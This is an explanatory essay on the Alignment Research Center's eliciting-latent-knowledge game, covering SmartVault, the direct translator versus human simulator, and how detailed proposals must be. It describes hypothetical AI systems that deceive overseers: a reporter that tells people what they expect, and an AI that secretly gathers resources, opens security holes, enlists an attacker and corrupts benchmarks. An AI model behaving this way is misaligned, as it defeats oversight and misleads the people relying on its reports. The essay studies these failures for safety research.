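# How precisely a training strategy must be specified in the eliciting-latent-knowledge game

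## What is the game about eliciting latent knowledge?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its overseers cannot check for themselves. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for ways to make powerful machine-learning systems safe. They had no solution, but they worked towards one through a game played on paper between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, which is a method for producing a model, covering its architecture, its data, and what the training rewards and how. The breaker describes a possible world in which that strategy would produce a model that gives false answers. According to ARC, the central difficulty is finding a way to translate between how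 an AI represents the world and how people do.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The central part of that system is the predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would show next. People watch these predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good. Another model learns to predict their judgments, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted video scores well. The scheme is attractive because nobody has to understand the actions, but this is also its weakness.

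The planner selects for videos that look good, which doesn't guarantee that the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example, in which a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens and leaves with the real one, while the video still looks perfect. The planner could also produce a misleading video without a thief, if some sequence of actions happens to feed the camera a false picture. Christiano and colleagues grant that extra cameras would help for a while, but they don't want to rely on them. This is partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get around any set of sensors, and partly because they dislike a situation where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

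Still, the predictor gets these videos right. When it predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft, its internal computation must somewhere reflect the photograph over the lens, or it would have predicted an empty pedestal. This is what ARC means by saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only video, and the video doesn't show the tampering. If the overseers could get a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" from that internal state, they could reject the bad plans without understanding how the tampering worked.

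### Training a reporter

To get such answers, ARC adds a reporter to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. In a neural network, it would be a second "head" that shares all the computation used to work out what is going on and differs from the first head only in what it outputs.

The hard part is working out how to train it. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines loss as a measure of how far a model's prediction is from its label, which is the answer the training data give as correct. The usual method for lowering the loss is gradient descent, which computes the loss, finds a small change to the model's internal numbers that would reduce it, makes that change, and repeats until the loss stops improving. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from an introductory course, compares this to a ball rolling down a hill. For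 the simple models on that page, gradient descent is guaranteed to reach the lowest loss. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and many quite different networks can fit the same data equally well. The loss depends only on the answers a model gives in training, so two models that give the same answers for different reasons have the same loss.

The obvious strategy, which ARC calls the baseline, is to train the reporter only on questions that humans can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything it does and easily spot any attempt at tampering. They label these scenes, and the reporter is trained on the labels. The hope is that it will still answer honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge and people can no longer understand the scenes. Christiano and colleagues thought this seemed plausible because the predictor already represents what is happening,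 so the most natural way for the reporter to answer questions might be to translate that representation into words.

### Two reporters with the same loss

To explain how the baseline could fail, the breaker has to describe how the predictor works inside. ARC's standard assumption is that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. A variable might represent a large fact, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or a tiny one, such as the voltage on a wire. The predictor takes the first part of the video and the actions as given, computes the joint probability distribution over all the other variables, and reads off the second part of the video. The people who label the training data use a different Bayes net. They see the whole video and the actions, infer the rest, and answer each question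 using the relevant variables in their own net.

Christiano and colleagues admit that no real neural network is this tidy. But they argue that a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about at least some of the world some of the time, and that it would be strange for a training strategy to work on a messy, realistic predictor but fail on this clean one.

In this test case there is a reporter that everyone would want. ARC calls it the direct translator. It takes the values that the predictor has already inferred and converts them into values for the human's variables. Suppose the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with options such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what sits at every point (x, y, z) in space. The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and picks the option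 that covers that location. (ARC cannot specify in general what these conversions should be, or show that they must exist. In simple cases like this one the right answer is clear enough to play the game with.)

The unwanted reporter is the human simulator. It takes the video and the actions from the predictor and ignores everything else the predictor has inferred. It then runs the human's reasoning on that video and outputs what a person would believe after watching it. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a 2022 contest for new strategies, describes ARC's worry that a search for just any mapping from the AI's Bayes net to the human's may find the human simulator.

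Suppose that in a training scene, a robber carries the diamond out in full view of the camera. Asked whether the diamond is in the room, both reporters answer no, which matches the label. In a scene after training, a clever plan has swapped the diamond for a flawless fake. The direct translator answers no because the predictor's internal state reflects the swap, while the human simulator answers yes because a person watching the video would see a diamond. The training data had no scenes like this, since nobody could have labelled them with confidence. The two reporters gave identical answers on the training data and so had identical loss.

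That assumes the labels are perfect. If a person labels even one scene wrongly, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and gets a *lower* loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see promising ways to reduce or tolerate them and because the baseline has a problem even without them. With perfect labels, it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would produce, and ARC considers that uncertainty enough to reject the strategy.

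*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal counterpart to this argument. It models the training set-up as a causal diagram and considers agents that perform as well as possible under every change of conditions it covers. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the pattern of the mistakes is learnable, every such agent ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator is flawless in training but would err in some situation outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between equally capable agents *may* still produce the simulator. The theorem doesn't give a probability for that outcome or cover strategies that favour one capable agent over another. It also assumes that the AI and the humans describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that ARC considers central. The paper therefore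 strengthens the case that the baseline fails, but doesn't change the case for or against most of ARC's other proposals.

A strategy can stop being indifferent by adding a regularizer, a penalty that favours one kind of model among those that fit the data equally well. A familiar kind penalizes complexity. Write L(r) for the question-answering loss of a reporter r, P(r) for its penalty, and λ for the weight on the penalty. Training then tries to minimize

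L(r) + λP(r).

With perfect labels, L is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator, so training favors whichever has the smaller penalty P, provided that it finds the minimum. Even the baseline implicitly relies on something like P. Without it, as Christiano and colleagues point out, nothing rules out a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana".

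### One round of the game

The argument over the baseline was already a round of the game, played informally. Christiano and colleagues break a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the human reason with different Bayes nets.
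3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that test case, which is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead, which is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This can mean asking for more detail and then pointing out an inconsistency, or arguing that training would arrive at the wanted reporter after all.

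If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker has to find a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy, though in practice ARC often first lets the builder revise the description of the desired reporter. ARC hopes the game ends with either a strategy that survives on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt that ELK is possible.

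For a wrong answer to count as a win, the breaker must show three things about the model. First, the model must understand the question. Being able to predict how people would use the relevant words in all sorts of hypothetical cases is good enough evidence of that. Second, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, which in practice means a plain question about the physical world and a central example of the thing in dispute. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a central example of robbery, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not. Third, the model must know that its answer is wrong. The best evidence for this is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

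ARC has no formal definition of knowledge for that last condition and leaves the verdict to human judgment. So far this has mattered less than one might expect, even though it could lead to disputes about what a machine really knows, because the counterexamples are blatant. The human simulator will answer that the diamond is in the room no matter how simple the question is or how well the predictor has modelled the theft.

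### Why one bad case is enough

A strategy fails in this game if there is one plausible case where it wouldn't work, even if it would work in nearly every other case. This standard is much stricter than the one engineers usually apply. ARC worries that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability may stop working soon after they pass that level, with little warning and not much time to invent a replacement. Any method that depends on the AI being unable to outsmart people carries this risk. ARC therefore wants strategies that work however large the models become and whatever they learn. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, applies the same standard to training on human feedback. He describes an AI that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage a convincing fiction for its overseers. He is far from certain that this would ever happen, but he can find no contradiction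 between the story and what he knows of the world, so he keeps looking for a better algorithm.

Working on paper is also practical, because a researcher can try many strategies against simplified cases in the time it would take to implement and test one. Some of the resulting objections will strike an outsider as "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", as Astral Codex Ten remarks, and the standard surely rules out ideas that would have worked well enough in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

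ARC compares every strategy the builder proposes with what it calls the unaligned benchmark, the ordinary training process that somebody would run if they didn't care about honest answers. The safe version has to use a similar amount of computation and do the original task about as well. Otherwise people would have a strong incentive to build the unsafe one.

The breaker therefore only has to show that a bad outcome is plausible. But nobody trains anything during the game, so in step 4 the breaker has to use the builder's description to predict what training would produce. For the baseline, one sentence of description was enough to see that the two reporters would have the same loss, whatever the architecture and however many scenes the humans labelled. Once the builder adds a penalty, the outcome depends on which reporter has the smaller penalty, and that can depend on exactly what the penalty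 measures and how. ARC's own proposals range from a one-line idea to pseudocode, which leaves open how much detail the builder must give for the breaker to make a prediction.

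## How precise must a proposal be before it can be broken?

The builder can open a round of the game with one loose sentence. Christiano and colleagues describe their practice in a passage headed "Informal steps", and their example of an opening move is "Maybe we could only label data points we're confident about?" Nobody could train a model from that, because it leaves open which scenes people label, how confident they have to be, how large the network is and when training stops. Each way of settling those questions gives a different training strategy, so a broad idea like this one covers many strategies.

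The breaker first tries to defeat the entire family with one counterexample. The builder starts to fill in details only if that proves difficult, and does so to make the breaker's job easier. Christiano's essay on his methodology, from earlier in 2021, describes the same order. He tries to tell a story in which a whole class of algorithms fails. If he can't, he makes the algorithm more concrete, which he finds makes failure stories easier to tell.

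The builder makes a proposal more detailed so that somebody else can try to break it. If the proposal survives until it is fully specified, the builder has a precise algorithm and no known story of how it fails. Christiano would then implement it, which he describes as in some sense just the last step of making it precise.

Until then, vagueness is a shortcut. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because they expect that they could formalize it if needed. The condition is that more precision must always be available on request, and it applies to the breaker's counterexample as much as to the builder's strategy. In practice they rarely make the request. (An appendix set in the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, is an exception, where they went unusually far into detail.)

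### Breaking a whole family at once

A breaker can get far without details, as one of ARC's own ideas shows. In it, AI assistants improve people's understanding of the world, and the better-informed people then operate the vault and label the scenes. There are several proposals for training such assistants safely, including debate and iterated amplification, but none is fully specified. Very roughly, they break a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can check the smallest ones directly.

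As the breaker, Christiano and colleagues didn't ask for the specification. They granted that the assistants would be honest and would do science as well as the available computation allowed. They then described a world where gradient descent acquires some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than anything resembling science would need. For example, a future model might predict how proteins fold, while a model that could also explain why they fold that way would take far more computation to train.

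The safe version has to be built on about the same budget as the unaligned benchmark, so in this world the budget runs out before people understand everything the predictor knows. A bad reporter could reason like the best-informed human that the budget can produce. It would pass every test in training but miss any tampering that relied on knowledge people still lacked. Christiano and colleagues left "a huge number of details" about the assistants vague because they believed this counterexample would apply to all of them. The argument depends on only one fact about the family, that the labels come from what people can learn by doing science within the budget.

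### The logic of the rule

ARC didn't put this rule into symbols, so what follows is a reconstruction with an invented example. Let S be the set of strategies that a broad idea covers and W the set of plausible worlds. A strategy solves the problem if it fails in no world in W. A breaker who defeats the whole family with one world has shown that

∃w ∈ W such that ∀s ∈ S, s fails in w.

In words, there is a world in which every strategy in the family fails. That settles the matter, and the builder has no reason to add detail. But the family can be hopeless even when no such world exists. It contains no solution whenever

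∀s ∈ S, ∃w ∈ W such that s fails in w.

The weaker claim is that every strategy fails in some world, though not necessarily the same one. It follows from the claim that all strategies fail in the same world, but doesn't imply it.

Suppose the builder's idea is to stop training the reporter before it learns to copy human judgment. The builder is considering three versions, which stop after 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The breaker has two possible worlds in mind. In the slow world, the reporter needs 50,000 steps to learn to translate what the predictor knows, and gives wrong answers until then. In the fast world, it translates correctly after 500 steps but becomes a human simulator by step 5,000.

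| Training stops after | Slow world | Fast world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | fails | works |
| 10,000 steps | fails | fails |
| 100,000 steps | works | fails |

None of the three strategies in the table is a solution, because each fails in at least one world. But at least one strategy succeeds in each world, so neither world is a counterexample to the whole family.

A builder who doesn't specify how long to train can avoid ever losing. If the breaker describes the slow world, the builder replies that they would train for longer, and if the breaker describes the fast world, the builder replies that they would stop sooner. Each reply is correct for the world that prompted it, but together they show only that for every world there is some strategy that works in it. That doesn't help a person who has to choose a training time without knowing which world they are in. The builder must therefore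 commit to a number first, and the breaker can then describe the world where that number fails.

A counterexample to one number doesn't rule out the others, so a builder with an infinite family could keep proposing new ones forever. The breaker can prevent this by giving a recipe that produces a bad world for every member of the family. In the example, any stopping time below 50,000 steps fails in the slow world and any above 5,000 fails in the fast one. Every possible number fails in at least one of the two worlds, so the builder doesn't have to name one.

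The builder might still escape with a strategy outside the family, perhaps one that stops training at some sign that the reporter has learned to translate. Whether that works depends on the sign, so the breaker can't answer until the builder describes it, unless the breaker finds a world where every candidate sign would mislead.

In real arguments, people can slip from the weaker statement to the stronger one. The alignment researchers Abram Demski and Alex Turner discussed a case of this in the comments on Demski's September 2022 LessWrong post about the game. Turner objected that arguments of this kind often conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when people should be asking which parameter settings would make the feared failure happen. In the terms used above, the breaker has found a world that defeats some members of the family and has dismissed the whole family. Demski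 answered that the builder is free to reply with exactly that argument, so the fault would lie with the players and not the game. Demski is right about the rules, but the builder still has to notice the slip and object to it, which is hard for someone playing both sides, as theorists often do.

### What the breaker owes in return

A breaker cannot describe an entire world, and most facts about it, such as who is president in 2024, do not affect whether a strategy works. The breaker therefore fills in the details that could change the outcome. If a vague counterexample turned out to be hard to make precise, Christiano and colleagues would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too much.

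In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said he starts by writing simple pseudocode for what the trained network might be computing, often with question marks where he thinks he could fill in the rest. He adds a simple world, with its own laws of physics and actors, in which that program does well. Then he needs an assumption about gradient descent that fits everything currently known about it, for instance that it finds the simplest program with a given loss.

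One bad program loops over possible actions until it finds one that it predicts will put smiling faces on camera. The story places this program in a world where the easiest way to do that is to kill everyone and put smiles in front of the lens. The builder's proposal can be much shorter. Christiano told Filan that most of his algorithms take the form of an objective to minimize with gradient descent. He then asks whether, in this story, minimizing that objective could plausibly lead to the bad program.

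A builder who doubts the breaker's story can ask for more detail. Christiano adds such detail to his own story about an AI that stages a convincing fiction for its overseers. The AI might fool them by setting configuration files in a way that opens security holes nobody understands, and by sending an innocent-looking email that really enlists an outside attacker. This could earn it a better score if its job was to design a computing cluster, because the attacker could corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano also specifies the training algorithm, down to spending 10% of the budget on human evaluations of the current planner's output. In a strict two-player game, the builder would specify the algorithm.

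The builder can also object that the breaker's simple model omits something important. In the argument about AI assistants, people learn by changing their Bayes net, but real learning is much more complicated. Christiano and colleagues don't think the difference matters there, but they say it would be "completely valid" for a builder to name an important property of human learning that the model leaves out and demand a test case that includes it. The breaker would then have to rebuild the counterexample to include that property.

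The builder can also attack the story's plausibility. The argument about assistants assumes that gradient descent can learn things that people doing science can't learn with the same resources. The builder could undermine the counterexample with a good argument that groups of people *could* learn all of those things, or by catching the breaker in a contradiction. Christiano and colleagues imagine a breaker who just answers "no" every time the builder asks whether people could learn about some feature of the world by a particular method. They didn't see how a builder would show that those answers can't all be true, which the builder would have to do to win.

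### A story that contradicted itself

Christiano did once catch himself in a contradiction. The algorithm under attack was imitative generalization, which tries to find knowledge that people can use instead of a network that nobody understands. He explained it to Filan as the search for a reference manual. People take the manual's contents as true and use them to predict some data, and gradient descent adjusts the manual so that their predictions improve. The manual should also seem plausible to them. If z is the manual and D the data, the search maximizes something like

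log P(z) + log P(D | z),

where P(z) is the probability that people give the manual's contents before they see the data, and P(D | z) is the probability that they give the data once they have the manual. The hope is that people who can predict the data this way will also understand enough to tell when somebody has hacked the camera.

Christiano called the algorithm "quite vague". It is a family of algorithms that differ in how they represent the manual, how they search for it and how they define the prior P(z). He tried to break the whole approach with one exotic world, in which the AI models everything in terms of things like atoms. The AI predicts what people do by simulating their atoms, and it has an easy way to read the data off the simulated computer. Any manual that lets people predict the data must then include all of that low-level physics.

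Adding a page on which atoms make up a person or a diamond doesn't improve the predictions, so the second term stays the same. The first term falls, because each extra claim is one more thing that might be false. The search therefore leaves the page out, and people could use the finished manual to locate atoms but not humans.

This story is impossible as told. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and it can't run a detailed physics simulation that includes itself. The builder had won the exchange, and Christiano reported "a temporary sigh of relief". But the breaker could repair the story. The AI has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, and it could do that with concepts still lower-level than human ones, or just alien and simpler. The manual would again contain whatever predicts the data and leave out the translation into human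 terms. Christiano thought this version probably *could* happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

The repair was possible because a vague counterexample is a family too, in this case a family of worlds, and the breaker needs only one consistent member. A contradiction in one version helps the builder only until the breaker finds a consistent one. To rule out the story entirely, the builder has to find a contradiction in something that every version shares. This exchange made the story more precise but left the algorithm as vague as it was at the start.

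### Hard cases in computer science

Theoretical computer scientists also judge algorithms by their worst case, and some of them have automated a version of the game. Course notes from the University of Washington give a small example, where the task is to find a constant c such that c × x equals x + x for every x. One program proposes a value for c, and another, the verifier, searches for an x where that value fails. The first proposal is c = 0. The verifier finds x = 1, where the answer should be 2 but c × x is 0. The next proposal is c = 2, the verifier finds no counterexample, and the loop ends.

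The input x = 1 rules out c = 0 and every other constant except 2, whereas x = 0 would not have ruled out any. ARC's breaker hopes to find a counterexample like x = 1 for a broad idea, one that also rules out versions nobody has proposed.

Unlike ARC's breaker, however, the verifier receives an exact candidate and has an exact test for failure. A later guide to theoretical research, drawn mostly from conversations with Christiano, has an example that shows how much an exact test helps. Suppose somebody wants a sorting algorithm that uses fewer than 2n log₂ n comparisons on a list of n items. For four items the limit is 16, so a critic can run a proposed algorithm on the list 4, 2, 1, 3 and count the comparisons. If the requirement is only that the number of comparisons grows no faster than some multiple of n log n, the critic's job is harder, because the multiple could be anything. If the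 requirement is that the algorithm be "fast enough", it isn't clear what a counterexample would look like.

Christiano thinks theorists are less exact in practice than their definitions suggest. A theorist might begin with a vague hard case, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with only two edges between them, and work out how the algorithm fails on it without listing the vertices. The theorist could list them, but nobody could write out every detail of a story about the world, because too much is going on in it. Christiano concedes that this difference gives the theorist better-grounded intuitions about what counts as a hard case, though he regards it as mostly one of degree.

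Christiano takes some encouragement from cryptography, where people at first just told stories about how an attacker might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at formal definitions of security. That is a fair precedent for starting vague, but it also suggests that the vagueness should eventually end. Christiano lists the imprecision of the problem statement among the reasons to be less hopeful about alignment than about other theoretical problems.

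### Yudkowsky's foreseeable difficulties

Christiano and colleagues point to a closer parallel in their own field, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2015 Arbital page *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that researchers have to predict certain problems before they can observe them. He worries that an AI might behave well until its abilities pass some threshold and badly afterwards. In some cases the AI would form no bad intention until it crossed the threshold, so researchers would get no warning even if they could read all its earlier thoughts.

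This is a reason to have a breaker, but Yudkowsky sets no standard for how much detail the breaker must give. His section of examples is an unfilled placeholder. A commenter on the Arbital page complains that people often haven't modeled these problems explicitly. The commenter's example is the claim that powerful AI will run into trouble if its designers don't understand how a system reasons about itself. The commenter says nobody had clearly described a state of AI capabilities in which this leads to catastrophe. Such a description would help show that the problem was critical and determine exactly what it was.

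ARC's test cases supply much of what the commenter asks for, because the breaker has to say how the predictor works and which bad reporter the training could produce. Christiano and colleagues see other differences too. They are more interested in the daily process of producing research than in the philosophy behind it, and more willing to accept weird counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely. They don't claim that their method is necessary for aligning powerful AI, and see its role as closer to that of proof in theoretical fields or experiment in empirical ones.

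### Where the threshold lies

ARC published no fixed threshold of precision. Christiano and colleagues write that the players stop adding detail when they "feel like we know who is going to win the game". That may work for a small group with shared intuitions, but it is harder for outsiders to apply, such as the people who submitted strategies for the 2022 prize.

Rohin Shah ran into this difficulty while summarizing Christiano's essay for an alignment research newsletter. He wrote a failure story that seemed to work against any algorithm. In it, the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that fails only in that circumstance, and then the circumstance arises. Shah couldn't see what made Christiano's own stories more concrete than this one.

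Christiano agreed that it was roughly where he would start. He would next say what the learned rule is and why it leads to disaster in that circumstance, then look for another model that does better in training or is easier to learn, which would make the story implausible. He can ask for more detail about any part of the story, but only a limited number of times, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one. After that he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. Shah replied that the method takes a fair amount of discretion and that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's intuitions yet.

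The guide that grew out of conversations with Christiano recommends more precision than the ELK report does. It recommends pseudocode, and often a full specification of both the algorithm and the counterexample, even when the researcher doesn't expect the details to change the verdict. This is because people learn a lot from working out exactly why an idea fails, and a vague sense that it is broken can be mistaken. By that standard, most of the strategies in the ELK report were "potshots", quick attempts that might have worked and from which ARC mainly learned where the difficulties were. This is advice for doing good research, though, and the breaker can win a round without following it.

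The strictest standard in the discussion of Christiano's essay came from a commenter who thought him too optimistic about alignment. The commenter wrote that a concrete scheme should be clear enough for an ordinary machine-learning practitioner to write a skeleton of the code, and that believing one could sketch a research approach later wasn't enough. ARC never adopted this rule, and many broad ideas fail long before anyone could write such a skeleton. But for an idea that no single world defeats, a code skeleton is a reasonable guess at what the builder would eventually have to provide.

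## What does a fully written-out proposal contain?

Christiano and colleagues wrote something close to a code skeleton in two appendices to the ELK report. One restates the problem in symbols, and the other gives the baseline strategy in Python-style pseudocode.

### The problem in symbols

A proposal starts with a model that somebody already knows how to train. Three things define the model: an architecture M_θ (where θ stands for all of its adjustable numbers), a loss ℒ(M_θ), and an optimization algorithm that searches for the values of θ with the lowest loss. Together they make up the unaligned benchmark. Christiano (2018) used this term before the game existed, as the title of a post in *Iterated Amplification*. The benchmark could predict video, but it could also learn to predict how people label images, or be an agent that acts in the world and receives a reward.

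The builder has to supply a modified architecture, M_θ⁺, and a modified training procedure. The new architecture takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs as the old one, but can then also answer a question Q in ordinary language. The new training procedure has to use a similar amount of computation. It can train everything together on a new loss, or train the benchmark first and then fine-tune it to answer questions.

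The strategy succeeds if the trained model meets three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks it Q, it does not give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

The third condition is the purpose of the exercise, but it would be easy to meet on its own. A predictor that outputs grey static for every action contains no information about whether a thief swapped the diamond, so it can't be concealing any. The second condition rules out this predictor because its predictions are useless.

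Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together make a counterexample convincing, to help judge what a model knows. Several restate what the breaker must show to win a round, while others relate the model's knowledge to its loss. Some part of the model's computation has to track the fact in question, and tracking it has to lower the model's loss. On the disputed input, the model's output also has to score much better in the real world than it would if the false answer were true.

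Suppose a thief has taped a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens, and the photograph lacks a faint flicker from the vault's lights that no person would notice. A predictor that leaves out the flicker scores well because the photograph is there, and would score worse if the camera had a clear view of the diamond. If the reporter still describes the view as clear, the breaker has a strong case that the model knew the view was blocked. The builder can still dispute this case, because the seven features are evidence of knowledge and not a definition of it.

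### Why the cost is part of the problem

ARC gives no figure for how much extra computation counts as "similar". Christiano and colleagues want the extra to be small, and ideally to grow more slowly than the computation the benchmark uses. If a new predictor took 100 times as much computation to train as an old one, making it answer questions honestly should take less than 100 times as much extra computation as before.

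Without a limit, some impractical methods would count as solutions, such as having people study the predictor until they understood it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who run it as a simulation. Working out the rules from the inside might have taken tens of thousands of years, but people with the code might need only a few years to see which parts of it correspond to familiar things, because the right match could be obvious once they found it. ARC would like to know how such a study would go, since it might suggest a loss function for training a reporter. But ARC doesn't expect anyone to have time for the study, so the incentive to build the unsafe version would remain.

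A strategy can also lose a round of the game by exceeding the limit on computation. The strategy that relied on AI assistants lost for this reason alone. So a builder has to describe the training procedure in enough detail for somebody to estimate roughly how much computation it would take.

### The predictor as code

The main text of the ELK report describes the predictor as two boxes, one that infers what is happening and a second that then produces the video. Christiano and colleagues call this a caricature. The pseudocode instead uses a variational autoencoder, a kind of model that represents data with hidden variables, here a list of numbers, z.

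The code contains no Bayes net. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Bayes net is only one test case, which ARC uses to make counterexamples precise, and the training strategies don't rely on it. The breaker can still assume that z holds the values of a Bayes net's variables.

Each training example has three parts: `before`, the camera footage up to the moment of decision; `action`, what the SmartVault does; and `after`, the footage that follows. The predictor consists of three functions that share the parameters θ:

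- `prediction` takes `before` and `action` and returns a probability distribution over z, which amounts to a forecast of what will happen.
- `posterior` takes `before`, `action` and `after` and returns a distribution over z that reflects what did happen.
- `observation` takes z and returns a distribution over `after`, which amounts to a guess at what the camera would show.

All three are autoregressive models, which generate a list of numbers one at a time, each depending on the ones before it.

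Training should make the footage that the camera really recorded as probable as possible. Computing that probability exactly would mean adding up the contributions of every possible z, which is usually far too much work. The standard method is to raise a lower bound on its logarithm instead. Write p for the distribution from `prediction` and q for the one from `posterior`. The bound is

log p(after | before, action) ≥ E[log p(after | z)] − KL(q ‖ p),

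where E is the average over values of z drawn from q. The first term on the right is high when z contains what `observation` needs to reproduce the footage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z)),

with the sum running over all values of z. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In this setting it is large when the footage came as a surprise, so that the explanation after the fact differs a lot from the forecast. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the bound equals the true value exactly when `posterior` gives the correct distribution over z.

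An invented example shows how the terms add up. Let z be a pair of numbers (d, c), where d is 1 if the diamond is in the room and 0 if not, and c is 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if not. A thief is at the door and the SmartVault tries to lock it. `prediction` gives a probability of 0.5 to (1, 1), where the lock holds, and 0.5 to (0, 0), where the thief visibly takes the diamond. The footage then shows the thief walking out with the diamond, so `posterior` puts all its probability on (0, 0). The KL divergence, using natural logarithms, is log(1/0.5), or about 0.693. If `observation` gives this exact footage a probability of 0.8 when z is (0, 0), that adds −log 0.8, or about 0.223. The total loss is about 0.916. The footage had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in advance, and −log 0.4 is also about 0.916, so the bound is exact in this case.

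ARC's printed code doesn't quite compute this. The text describes the standard bound, which uses values of z drawn from the posterior, as in *Diverse and Accurate Image Description Using a Variational Auto-Encoder* (2017) and elsewhere. The printed function draws z from `prediction` instead, and it seems to reverse the two distributions in the KL divergence. The first error would be serious because `posterior` would then affect only the KL term, and the easiest way to reduce that term to zero is to copy `prediction` and ignore the new footage.

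In the example, `posterior` would still give a probability of 0.5 that the diamond was safe even after the camera had shown the thief leaving with it. A reporter that translated z perfectly would be wrong half the time. The mistake is surely a slip, and anyone who knows the standard bound can correct it. The one-line description in words was more reliable than the code here, but a mistake like this is much easier to find once the code exists.

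### The reporter as code

The function `reporter_loss` computes the loss for one training example in five steps:

1. It draws `before`, `action` and `after` from the dataset.
2. A person looks at all three and poses a question, using the function `pose_question`.
3. `posterior` produces its distribution over z, and the code draws a single z from it.
4. `reporter` receives the question and z, and returns an answer.
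5. A person who has seen the footage judges the answer, using the function `loss_for_answer`. A good answer gets a loss of 0, and no answer gets less than 0.

The baseline's defining restriction is that the question should be one the person thinks has an unambiguous answer. This restriction is just a comment inside `pose_question`, and most of the other functions are no more detailed.

| Function | What the appendix gives |
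|---|---|
| `prediction` | a comment describing its output |
| `posterior` | a comment describing its output |
| `observation` | a comment describing its output |
| `loss` (for the predictor) | a full body |
| `pose_question` | a comment on which questions to ask |
| `loss_for_answer` | a comment on the range of the loss |
| `reporter` | a comment describing its task |
| `reporter_loss` | a full body |

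Only the two loss functions have bodies, and what those bodies do is connect the other six functions. A programmer couldn't run any of this without first choosing the size and layout of the networks, finding a dataset and deciding how to compute the KL divergence. (The two human functions need no program, since people would carry them out.)

The breaker can still work out a reporter's loss on any scene, given a description of the reporter's behavior and an assumption about how people judge answers. It can also easily estimate the compute and human time needed for training, since each example takes one run of `posterior`, one run of `reporter` and some human attention. If training the reporter leaves θ unchanged, the predictor's loss doesn't change, so the baseline automatically meets the second condition. It meets the first as long as the reporter isn't too large, although the code doesn't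 limit its size.

If two reporters have the same loss, the breaker can't determine from the code which one gradient descent would find. The code also gives no way to compare their complexity or running time, which matters once the builder adds a penalty term to this loss.

### Where the two reporters tie

Quantifying the tie requires a rule for `loss_for_answer`. In an appendix on labelling errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest a simple one, which gives an answer a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative and 0 otherwise. Training the reporter to match a person's exact answer would be less forgiving, because every arbitrary habit in how people phrase things would favor the human simulator.

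Suppose z = (d, c) as before, and the question is whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator reads d. The human simulator uses c to work out what the camera shows, then answers as a person watching would.

| Scene | z | Direct translator | Loss | Human simulator | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet night, in training | (1, 1) | yes | 0 | yes | 0 |
| The thief leaves in full view, in training | (0, 0) | no | 0 | no | 0 |
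| A flawless fake, after training | (0, 1) | no | 1 | yes | 0 |

On the training scenes both reporters have a loss of 0, the lowest possible, so gradient descent stays at whichever one it reaches. The last row shows the loss that people *would* assign if they judged the scene, since they would see a diamond and mark the true answer as wrong. If one training scene in 1,000 were like this, the direct translator would have an average loss of 0.001 and the human simulator would still have 0. `pose_question` therefore has to keep such scenes out, but it contains only what a person *thinks* is unambiguous, and a flawless fake could get through because it looks unambiguous.

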